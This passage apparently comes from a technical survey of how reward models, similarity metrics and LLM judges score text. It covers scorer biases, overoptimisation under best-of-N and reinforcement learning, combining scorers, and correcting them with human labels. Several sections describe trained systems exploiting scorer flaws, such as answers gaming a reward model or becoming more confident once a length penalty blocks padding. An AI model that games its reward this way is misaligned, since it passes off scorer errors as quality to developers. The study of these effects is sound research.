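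One reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

Bias may not explain the whole drop, because a concise solution to a mathematical problem leaves out working that a scorer could use to check it. Skywork-Reward did especially badly in mathematics, at 28.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since worked hard on this weakness.

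### The same meaning in different words

A scorer that judges content should keep its preference when both answers change in wording but not in meaning. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* with 28 changes to the inputs of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation and quotation marks around the text. The ten reward models tested, seven scalar and three generative, were among the best on the original benchmark.

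All of the reward models lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. The clearest case is in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case, so some of the original score had come from the formatting.

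The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

The 28 changes are not equally relevant to everyday use. One adds the comment "bad" to each line of a correct program, which might make a human reader hesitate too. Paraphrasing is closer to the variation found in practice, and it did less harm. In chat, a reward model that Wu and colleagues had trained themselves lost 5.0 points under paraphrasing, compared with 15.9 under the other changes together.

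They then trained a second model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and its paraphrase. On chat items, this model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 82.6% when the items were changed, while the ordinary model's fell from 93.6% to 78.3%. The penalty also helped with changes that were not paraphrases. When each model chose the best of 64 answers, an LLM judge tended to prefer the second model's choices.

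### Changing one feature at a time

*RM-Bench* changes length and formatting together in some of its comparisons. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a more targeted check, which rewrites only the preferred answer to remove a feature such as its formatting or tone while keeping the content. If a reward model scored the two barbecue invitations at 2.1 and 1.4, and the first dropped to 1.2 once its exclamation marks were removed, the preference would have flipped for a reason unrelated to the content.

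Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied this kind of control to five scalar reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. To test for length bias, they had a language model write a correct solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems (171 words on average), an incorrect solution (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A scorer that ignores padding should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

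An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually chose the correct solution when that one was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, so it is no longer safe to assume that a reward model favours length. They often chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one, although they did well when both were short. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

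*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models gave lower average scores to longer mathematical solutions. This is weaker evidence because it averages raw scores over different problems, and harder problems usually need longer solutions.

Fein and colleagues also found that hedging had a large effect. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When an answer was wrong, all five models still scored it higher without the hedge, even though that version is more misleading.

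In another test, the user suggested an answer in the question. The researchers kept only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Prefers the user's wrong suggestion | Prefers the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
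| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Even the best model abandoned a correct answer in almost a quarter of cases because the user had suggested another. All these tests use questions with a known answer, since it is hard to say how long or confident a response to an open-ended instruction should be.

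### When a length correction removes real quality

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as one of its baselines. If a 1,500-character answer scores 0.5 higher than a 600-character one, this penalty takes 0.9 more from the longer answer, which then trails by 0.4. Because the penalty depends only on length, the result is the same whether the extra 900 characters are padding, which makes it right, or the safety advice the user asked for, which makes it wrong.

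Locally weighted regression is more flexible because it doesn't assume that each extra character changes the score by the same amount. It estimates the average score of answers at each length and subtracts it. But like the length control that Krishnappa and colleagues used on BERTScore, it also removes any real differences in quality that correlate with length.

A correlation between length and score doesn't show whether a correction should penalise or reward length. On RewardBench 2, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.27, but it was among the models that gave padded solutions lower scores in the controlled test. Both findings can be true if longer answers in the benchmark are often better. A developer who saw only the correlation might add a length penalty and worsen the model's bias against added length.

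Fein and colleagues estimated the bias from pairs that differ only in padding. They took the reward model's internal vectors for the padded and concise versions of the same correct solutions and averaged the differences, which gave a direction p that represents verbosity. With p scaled to length 1, they removed that component from the vector h of every answer before the model computed a score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

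Because both versions of a solution are correct, the direction should contain little information about correctness. When the models chose among 64 candidate answers to each of 512 general instructions, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. The chosen answers improved for four of the five reward models, by a measure that corrects for length. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, while the share of correct choices in school mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique failed for agreement with the user, because it reduced justified as well as unjustified agreement.

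Training a model against a score corrected for one bias can introduce another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with Skywork-Reward-V2, subtracting 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident. The model answered fewer free-form trivia questions correctly, although its multiple-choice results held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training-run levels, so the penalty caused the change. The model probably learned to raise its score by sounding surer because it could no longer do so by writing more.

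This result comes from one small model and one rather blunt penalty, repeated with four random seeds. Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but a system trained with the corrected score then writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no measurement on the fixed set alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. A developer who corrects for length should therefore select or train with the corrected score, then check the new answers for accuracy, completeness and tone.

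### A scorer that defines its own best answer

Developers can identify and measure length and tone biases. *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) makes a broader argument about all scorers that work without a reference answer.

Such a scorer is a function M(x, y) of an input x and an output y. A text generator uses the same two ingredients, because it assigns scores to possible outputs for an input and searches for a high-scoring one. Every reference-free scorer therefore has a best output for each input:

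y* = the y with the highest M(x, y)

A system that always found y*, the output the scorer rates highest, would get the top score by definition, whatever people thought of its writing. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the scorer favours systems similar to its underlying model, and that it can give a better answer a lower score because it differs from what that model would produce.

Their example is a German sentence about a man who isn't ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". The human translation says that he has quite a hangover. Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, gave it −1.6. It gave a better score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat". The metric's own translation model had produced that version, so a high score was to be expected.

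High-scoring outputs are easy to find even when the scorer can't generate text. COMET-QE is a neural network trained on human ratings to predict the quality of a translation from the source text alone. In one experiment, an existing translation system produced several candidates for each German sentence, and the one COMET-QE scored highest was kept, a method called best-of-N. The average score was 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in a 2019 translation competition. Reference-based metrics often ranked outputs optimised in this and similar ways in the middle of the competition's systems or lower. People didn't judge these outputs, so their quality remains uncertain.

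Deutsch and colleagues also used the optimised outputs as references and scored the competing systems against them with BERTScore. These scores correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and at 0.92 with COMET-QE's. This suggests that scoring without a reference is much like comparing with a hidden reference that the scorer supplies. But part of the correlation would appear even without bias, because good translations resemble one another. They acknowledge that an earlier study found no sign that similarity to Prism-src's own translations had distorted its ranking of systems.

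### Does the argument apply to reward models?

The formal part does. A reward model r(x, y) has a highest-scoring answer to every instruction, and it also defines a complete language model once a developer combines it with an existing one. If π₀ is the original model, the ideal result of training it on r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from π₀, is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

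The answer a scorer rates highest may also be one that people rate well. How far the scorer's ratings differ from people's depends on how it was trained. Prism-src's score is the probability a translation model assigns to a translation, so it is necessarily higher for translations that model would write. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations, and fewer systems outscored the human translators on it than on Prism-src. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings made the bias milder.

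A scalar reward model trained on human choices is closer to COMET-QE. One trained on GPT-4o's choices learns another language model's standard, and an implicit reward is computed from a language model's own probabilities, as in Prism-src. The argument also applies to similarity metrics if a language model writes the references, since Claude is the best possible system under BLEU when the references are Claude's.

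Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human references and using reference-free scores only to diagnose a system's behaviour. This advice suits translation better than open-ended instructions, where a single reference is little help in judging a response.

### Reward models from the same family as the system

Malik and colleagues tested directly for family bias by having reward models built on three families of language model (Tulu, Llama and Qwen) rank answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Reward models from each family ranked that family's answers slightly higher than other reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the bias. It remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The training data also had an effect, as reward models trained on the Tulu preferences ranked Tulu's answers higher still.

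Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model, compared with the median of the other language models, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but were 0.2 to 0.4 for particular language models. These results are harder to interpret, because an answer typical of a strong model may deserve a higher score.

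Even a slight family bias can decide a comparison between similar systems. Suppose two systems are equally good, the gaps between their scores have a standard deviation of 1, and family bias adds 0.1 to one system's scores. That system will win on 54% of instructions. Over 1,000 instructions, its lead is two and a half standard errors from a tie, which most evaluators would consider significant. Repeating the comparison with a reward model from an unrelated family is an easy way to check for this bias.

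A shared model family seems to help in training. Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model with several reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that makes high-scoring answers more probable. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last column shows a separate experiment, with its own tests, in which the reward models chose the best of 16 answers.

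| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |

The Llama-based reward model had the highest benchmark score and was the best at choosing among finished answers, but training with it barely improved the Tulu model. The two models come from the same original Llama model and differ only in their later training, so a reward model has to be quite closely related to the model it trains to help much. It is unclear why this matters so much. A developer may want a closely related reward model for training and an unrelated one for evaluation.

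### What happens when selection goes too far

Using a reward model to select answers or train a language model favours answers that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but true quality falls. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, illustrates how this happens because a larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

Take an answer that scores higher than a share u of everything the model would write for an instruction. It wins a round of N samples if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Since it could be any of the N samples, best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that win gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original:

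shift = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The formula gives the maximum shift, because ties between answers reduce it. For N = 16, the maximum is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

Suppose 1% of the model's answers contain a flaw, such as an invented but precise statistic, that makes the reward model score them above every good answer.

| N | Largest possible shift, in nats | Chance that a flawed answer wins |
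|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 92% |

The flaw hardly matters at N = 4, where the benefit of choosing among four answers probably outweighs it, but at N = 256 the flawed answer nearly always gets the highest score. The reward model is the same in both cases, and testing it on randomly chosen answers would seldom have revealed the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the resulting curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. With d as the square root of the shift, true quality under best-of-N followed:

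true quality = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. For reinforcement learning, the fitted formula was d × (α − β × ln d) instead. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a shift of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. Sixteen samples give 90% of the peak improvement. Best-of-N moves slowly because each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way and can move a model much further, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the original.

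Recent results cover only part of the curve, but they show how much depends on the set-up. Malik and colleagues tested closely related reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 50 to 69, and found that training with any of them gave the Tulu model a score of about 60 on the nine tests. Training with a reward model that had learned from deliberately flipped preferences reduced the score from 54.1 to 38.0. The researchers reported the best checkpoint of each run, so their results would not show any later decline. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, 600 steps of training reduced accuracy on trivia questions with a length penalty but not without one.

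### Why a reward model should not grade a system trained on it

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then scores, on average, 2.5 points above the mean. Only 1.25 points of that is better quality. The rest is error, because selecting by score favours positive errors as much as it favours quality. Measuring the improvement with the same reward model would therefore give twice the true value.

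A second reward model with unrelated errors would give the correct value, 1.25. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, it would give about 1.9. Using another reward model therefore helps only if its errors differ from the first model's, so it should have different preference data and a different base model. Human judgements of a sample of the new answers are better still.

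The same caution applies when the link is indirect, for example when a developer has used the reward model to filter training data or to choose the preferred answers for DPO. The system has then learned partly from the reward model's mistakes, while a rival trained some other way has not. As a result, the reward model's scores will exaggerate the system's lead over the rival.

People can also write text specifically to deceive a learned scorer, so scores for answers from untrusted sources need additional checks.

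Systems can exploit similarity metrics too, even when the references are hidden. A system can't look up the best answer to a particular instruction, but it can learn what usually raises the overlap, such as common phrases or a favourable length. In the study by Böhm and colleagues, for instance, the summariser with the highest ROUGE score also produced the longest summaries. A system can also treat its own samples as possible references, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding, which shifts its answers towards whatever the chosen metric measures.

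A reference limits the harm that optimising a score can do. The text with the highest possible BLEU score against a single reference is the reference itself, which is an acceptable answer if its writer did a good job. A reward model may give its highest score to a text that nobody has ever read. This difference may help explain why training on BLEU did not ruin the answers in the experiments by Chang and colleagues, even though BLEU is easy to exploit. The limit is weaker in practice, because a system that doesn't know the reference can only aim for partial overlap, which a nonsensical answer can also reach.

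## Combining scorers and correcting them with human labels

A reward model can miss a wrong date that comparison with a reference answer would reveal, while BLEU can give a good answer a low score just because its wording differs from the reference. Because the two make errors on different answers, combining them may be more accurate than using either alone. Developers can also use a few hundred human judgements to decide how much weight to give each scorer or to measure how far a scorer's average is off.

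### When two scorers beat one

Suppose two scorers each agree with people on 75% of pairs, and a developer averages their scores. As in the earlier calculation for several references, assume that each score gap is the true quality gap plus a normally distributed error. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

agreement of the average = Φ(0.67 × √(2/(1 + ρ)))

| Correlation between the errors | Agreement of the average |
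|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 76% |
| 1 | 75% |

Averaging therefore helps only to the extent that the scorers' errors differ. Scorers of the same kind often make the same errors. In Han and Kim's study, three LLM judges from different providers contradicted the voter together more than four times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Combining scorers of different kinds looks more promising. Fan and colleagues found that ROUGE, a scalar reward model and several LLM judges had similar accuracies but agreed little after correcting for chance.

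Equal weighting also requires scorers of similar quality. Suppose the second scorer agrees with people on only 60% of pairs and its errors are independent of the first scorer's. After the developer puts both on the same scale, their plain average agrees with people on about 74% of pairs, slightly less than the better scorer alone. The best possible weights would give 76%.

### Averaging BLEU and a reward model

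BLEU runs from 0 to 1, whereas a reward model's scores may range over tens of points, so adding the raw numbers would leave the decision to the reward model. Chang and colleagues therefore converted both to z-scores before averaging them. A z-score is the distance from the scorer's mean, in standard deviations:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that, over all the answers, the BLEU scores have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the reward model's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5.

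| | BLEU | Reward model | BLEU, z-score | Reward model, z-score | Average z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.18 | 1 | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.40 |
| Answer B | 0.09 | 4 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.05 |

Answer B has the higher raw sum, 4.09 to 1.18, but answer A has the higher average z-score because its lead on BLEU is larger relative to that metric's usual spread.

Chang and colleagues computed the means and standard deviations over all examples together. The reward model's scores shift by arbitrary amounts from one instruction to another, which widens their overall spread and gives the reward model less weight than it should have. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the score gaps within pairs would avoid this.

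The average of the reward model's score and BLEU, computed with a single reference from Claude, agreed with Arena voters more often than either score alone. The paper's text doesn't give a percentage for the average, but the 8-billion-parameter reward model alone reached 76.7% and BLEU just over 72%. If their errors were independent, the average would reach about 82% under the model described above, though noisy votes would lower that figure. The gap between that estimate and the real result would show how many errors the two scorers share.

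Combining the reward model with BLEU did not help in training. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 instructions, training on the average of the two scorers gave a benchmark score of 43.9, compared with 44.1 for the reward model alone and 45.3 for BLEU alone. The differences are small, and the comparison somewhat favoured BLEU because the researchers had chosen the instructions on which the untrained model's BLEU scores were lowest. Still, a scorer that agrees with people more often on finished answers isn't necessarily better to train on.

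### PrefBERT: learning how to use a reference

Developers can train a single scorer to compare an answer with a reference as people would, instead of averaging two scorers. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* with PrefBERT, a small text encoder with 150 million parameters.

PrefBERT is trained on about 19,000 examples, each containing a reference answer, a generated answer and a rating of the generated answer from 1 to 5. The ratings come from two existing collections, one mainly of long answers and the other of medium to long ones. PrefBERT takes both answers together as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared difference between this number and the rescaled rating, (rating − 1)/4.

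PrefBERT, which Li and colleagues call a reward model, doesn't take the instruction as input, so it is closer to a similarity metric trained to identify which differences matter.

The researchers used four scorers to train two Qwen2.5 models that could already follow instructions. The scalar reward model they compared, GRM-Llama-3B, has 20 times as many parameters as PrefBERT and was trained on 80,000 preferences. The test set contained about 3,300 requests: Reddit questions, general instructions, and writing tasks derived from web documents. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5.

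| Training | 3-billion model, mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 | 1.5-billion model, mean rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 3.59 | 53.2% | 3.21 | 38.9% |
| GRPO with reward model | 3.99 | 71.6% | 3.79 | 65.7% |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 70.7% | 3.74 | 65.4% |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 47.9% | 2.47 | 6.5% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 40.7% | 2.62 | 8.8% |
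| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 14.1% | 2.57 | 14.6% |

PrefBERT did about as well as the much larger reward model. According to Li and colleagues, human evaluation showed that training with the reward model made models write overly long answers, which probably raised their ratings from GPT-4. People also preferred answers from models trained with PrefBERT to answers from models trained with the two similarity metrics.

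Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse, whereas Chang and colleagues had found BLEU nearly as good as a reward model. A likely reason is that many of the references were worse, at least by GPT-4's standards, than what the models could already write. Learning to reproduce the references did the most damage to the larger model (last row of the table). Some references came from Reddit users and others from a 2022 language model. Chang and colleagues mostly started from models without instruction training, which had more to gain from imitation.

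PrefBERT used the same references and still improved both models, so it can't simply reward closeness to them. It may have learned what a good answer looks like from the ratings it was trained on, regardless of the reference. This would be easy to test by giving it references that belong to other questions. If its scores hardly changed, they would depend little on the references.

### Judging correctness against a reference

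When a reference contains a definite answer, the scorer only has to decide whether the response reaches the same result. Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench to measure how well scorers do this. They collected reasoning problems from 41 sources, had 22 language models answer them, and asked at least two people to check each answer. The standard set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. A harder set has 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two.

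| Scorer | Type | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Program with fixed rules | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 73.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | LLM judge | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion parameters | Judge trained for this task | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | Judge trained for this task | 92.6% | 87.9% |

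Guessing scores 50% on the standard set. On the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a scorer that rejected everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o scores only slightly more than that. Math-Verify's 76.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that fails to recognise unfamiliar notation will reject many responses, and most of those are wrong anyway.

The trained 3-billion-parameter judge came close to gpt-oss-120b on the hard set. Small models can evidently learn to compare an answer with a known solution.

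Accuracy also fell as the answers became less constrained. On the standard set, gpt-oss-120b judged 99.2% of multiple-choice responses correctly but only 91.4% of those with a free-form text answer, even though these also had a definite solution. These figures don't apply to qualities without a definite solution, such as the tone of a barbecue invitation. Such a judge could check whether the invitation gives the right day, and a reward model could score the rest, much as a checklist separates the parts of an instruction.

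### AutoMetrics: choosing the weights from a few labels

With more than two scorers, somebody has to decide which to include and how much each should count. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, published a procedure in December 2025 that makes these choices from fewer than 100 human ratings. It has four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model reads the task description and some rated examples, and writes 17 evaluators for the task. Ten judge a single criterion and five use a rubric. One judge prompt includes examples, and another results from automatic prompt optimisation.
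2. **Retrieve.** A search tool and a language model pick the most relevant candidates from these 17 and a bank of 48 existing metrics, which includes reward models. Only 19 of the 48 work without a reference.
3. **Regress.** A statistical model weights the candidates by how well they predict the human ratings. The procedure keeps the best few and fits the weights again.
4. **Report.** The developer receives the chosen metrics with their weights and correlations.

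The regression step uses partial least squares. It converts every metric to z-scores, which form the columns of a table X, and looks for the weights w that make the weighted sum vary most closely with the human ratings y:

w = the weights of total length 1 with the highest cov(Xw, y)²

One method weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the human ratings. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1. This method is robust when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings, because ordinary regression would then fit the noise. However, it ignores overlap between metrics. If the first two are nearly identical, together they still get four-fifths of the weight, although the second adds almost no information.

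A negative weight can be correct for a metric such as length, since longer responses may be less concise. Ryan and colleagues allow negative weights for existing metrics but discard any generated evaluator that receives one, because it was prompted to reward quality.

The table shows Kendall correlations with human ratings, with Qwen3-32B as the only judge. The fine-tuned model is a small text encoder trained directly on the same ratings.

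| Task | Best existing metric | Fine-tuned model | LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.246 | 0.076 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Helpfulness in chat | 0.327 | 0.039 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Code completion | 0.138 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
| Travel planning | 0.074 | 0.223 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

AutoMetrics came first on all five tasks. Its largest gain over an LLM judge was 33.4% according to the abstract, but the figures for product descriptions, 0.382 against the judge's 0.272, imply about 40%. On chat, the task closest to general instruction-following, the full procedure beat a plain LLM judge by 0.008 and the best single metric by 0.015. The gains were larger on specialised tasks, where general scorers predicted human preferences poorly. Two of these tasks have small datasets, with 100 product descriptions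 and 72 travel plans, so their results are uncertain.

The results also depend on the judging model. With GPT-4o-mini, the correlation for travel planning was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for a plain judge. The correlations are for the finished combinations, so they don't measure how much the reward models in the bank contributed.

Training a new scorer on so few ratings worked badly on most tasks, which supports choosing among existing scorers instead. Even a well-chosen scorer gives only an estimate with unknown bias, and averaging over more instructions doesn't remove that bias.

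### Correcting a scorer's average

Human labels can remove this bias instead. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer system A's answers to system B's. People have compared the two systems' answers to 200 randomly chosen instructions, and a scorer has compared them on the same 200 and another 2,000.

People prefer A in 55% of the labelled comparisons. The scorer prefers A in 63% of the labelled ones and 62% of the unlabelled ones, and it agrees with people on 75% of pairs. These percentages correspond to the following counts:

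| | Scorer prefers A | Scorer prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 93 | 17 | 110 |
| People prefer B | 33 | 57 | 90 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

On the labelled comparisons, the scorer overstates A's share by eight points (63% compared with 55%). The obvious remedy is to subtract eight points from its result on the unlabelled ones, which gives 62% − 8% = 54%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply it to comparing two systems, using a general form with an adjustable weight w:

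estimate = h + w × (s_U − s_L)

Here h is the people's share for A, and s_U and s_L are the scorer's shares on the unlabelled and labelled comparisons. A weight of 0 ignores the scorer, and a weight of 1 gives the full correction. For any fixed weight the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, however biased the scorer is. The weight affects only the precision:

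variance = Var(Y − wF)/L + w² × Var(F)/U

Y is 1 when people prefer A and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 when the scorer rates A higher and 0 otherwise. L and U are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled comparisons. The standard error is the square root of this variance.

For the full correction, the first term depends on how much Y − F varies. With 50 disagreements in 200 pairs, its variance is 0.244, hardly less than the 0.248 of the human votes themselves. The correction has exchanged one source of noise for another of almost the same size, and the unlabelled comparisons then add a little more. The weight with the lowest variance is:

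w = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(F)] = 0.1185 / (1.1 × 0.2331) ≈ 0.46

| Method | Estimated share for A | Standard error | 95% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, all 2,200 | 62.1% | 0.010 | 60.1% to 64.1% | Not applicable, because of its bias |
| Labels alone | 55.0% | 0.035 | 48.1% to 61.9% | 200 |
| Full correction | 54.0% | 0.037 | 46.8% to 61.2% | 185 |
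| Best weight | 54.5% | 0.031 | 48.5% to 60.6% | 257 |

The scorer alone suggests that A wins decisively, but its narrow interval is probably centered on the wrong number. The full correction removes the bias but gives a slightly less precise estimate than the 200 human labels alone. Using the best weight improves precision, but only as much as 57 extra human labels would, despite the 2,000 scored comparisons. The result still doesn't establish that people prefer A.

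### What 75% agreement is worth

Scoring more comparisons would hardly help. With an unlimited number, the share of labels that a developer saves approaches the squared correlation between the scorer's verdicts and people's. If both prefer each system about half the time, an agreement rate of p means a correlation of 2p − 1, so:

share of labels saved = (2p − 1)²

| Agreement with people | Correlation | Labels saved | What 200 labels become worth |
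|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 9% | 220 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 25% | 267 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 392 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

A scorer that agrees with human judges 75% of the time saves only a quarter of the human labels. At that agreement rate, the full correction does no better than ignoring the scorer, and at lower rates it does worse.

The same conversion can be used to estimate how many labels the scorers in Chang and colleagues' Arena results would save. If those agreement rates held for a comparison of two particular systems, the reward model (76.7% agreement) would save about 29% of the labels, BLEU with five references (74.2%) about 23%, and always choosing the longer answer (65.1%) about 9%.

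Disagreement among people also limits how much a scorer can reduce the number of human votes needed. If each voter sides with the majority 80% of the time, a scorer that always picked the majority's choice would agree with 80% of votes and reduce the number needed by 36%.

### Which scorers save the most labels

Gao and colleagues use this reasoning to evaluate scorers. For each pair of systems, they compute the difference between the two systems' scores on each input, correlate the scorer's differences with the human ones, and square the correlation. They then average the squared correlations over all pairs. A value of 0.4 means a developer needs about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision.

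They tested the measure on six machine-translation datasets with 25 to 35 metrics each. On every dataset, it correlated with the number of labels each metric saved in resampling experiments, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. In an example with Czech and Ukrainian, both BLEU and MetricX, a neural translation metric, gave narrower intervals than human labels alone, but MetricX narrowed them much more. The scorer-only intervals of GEMBA, which prompts a language model to rate translations, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

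A scorer can save many human labels and still be bad at ranking systems on its own. In the invented example with systems A, B and C, scorer X agreed with people on 60% of pairs and ranked the systems correctly, while scorer Y agreed on 90% but always erred in favour of B and wrongly put it first. X would save about 2% of the labels by Gao and colleagues' measure, and Y about 76%. Y's consistent bias does no harm once it is measured with human labels. X saves so few because its verdicts barely predict individual votes. Even a scorer that usually prefers the worse answer can save labels, because the weight w then becomes negative.

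### Conditions for the correction

The labelled comparisons must be a random sample of all the comparisons. If people label only short conversations, and the scorer is more biased on long ones, the correction will be too small. People must also label answers from the systems under test. When a developer trains a system on a reward model, the reward model's scores rise faster than the system's quality, and labels for an earlier version's answers can't be used to measure the difference.

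Both systems should answer the same instructions. When Gao and colleagues used different inputs for the two systems, the variance of the corrected estimate rose by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. The increase would probably be larger for reward models than for most metrics, because the arbitrary offsets in reward-model scores would no longer cancel.

The developer has to estimate the best weight from the human labels, and with few labels the standard error comes out too small. In simulations of two equally good systems with only 20 labels, the usual significance test gave false positives in up to 12.3% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test kept the rate near 5%. This test randomly reverses the signs of the score differences many times and checks how often chance alone produces a result as large as the observed one. It is somewhat less likely to detect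 real differences.

A similar problem arises if a developer chooses and weights scorers with AutoMetrics and then corrects the combined score using the same labels. The combination would look better than it is because its weights were fitted to those labels. Using separate labels for the correction avoids this.

Gao and colleagues' real data all come from translation, where metrics tend to track human ratings better than they do for open-ended requests. For an open-ended request such as writing a barbecue invitation, the estimate is still unbiased, but it will probably save less human labeling.
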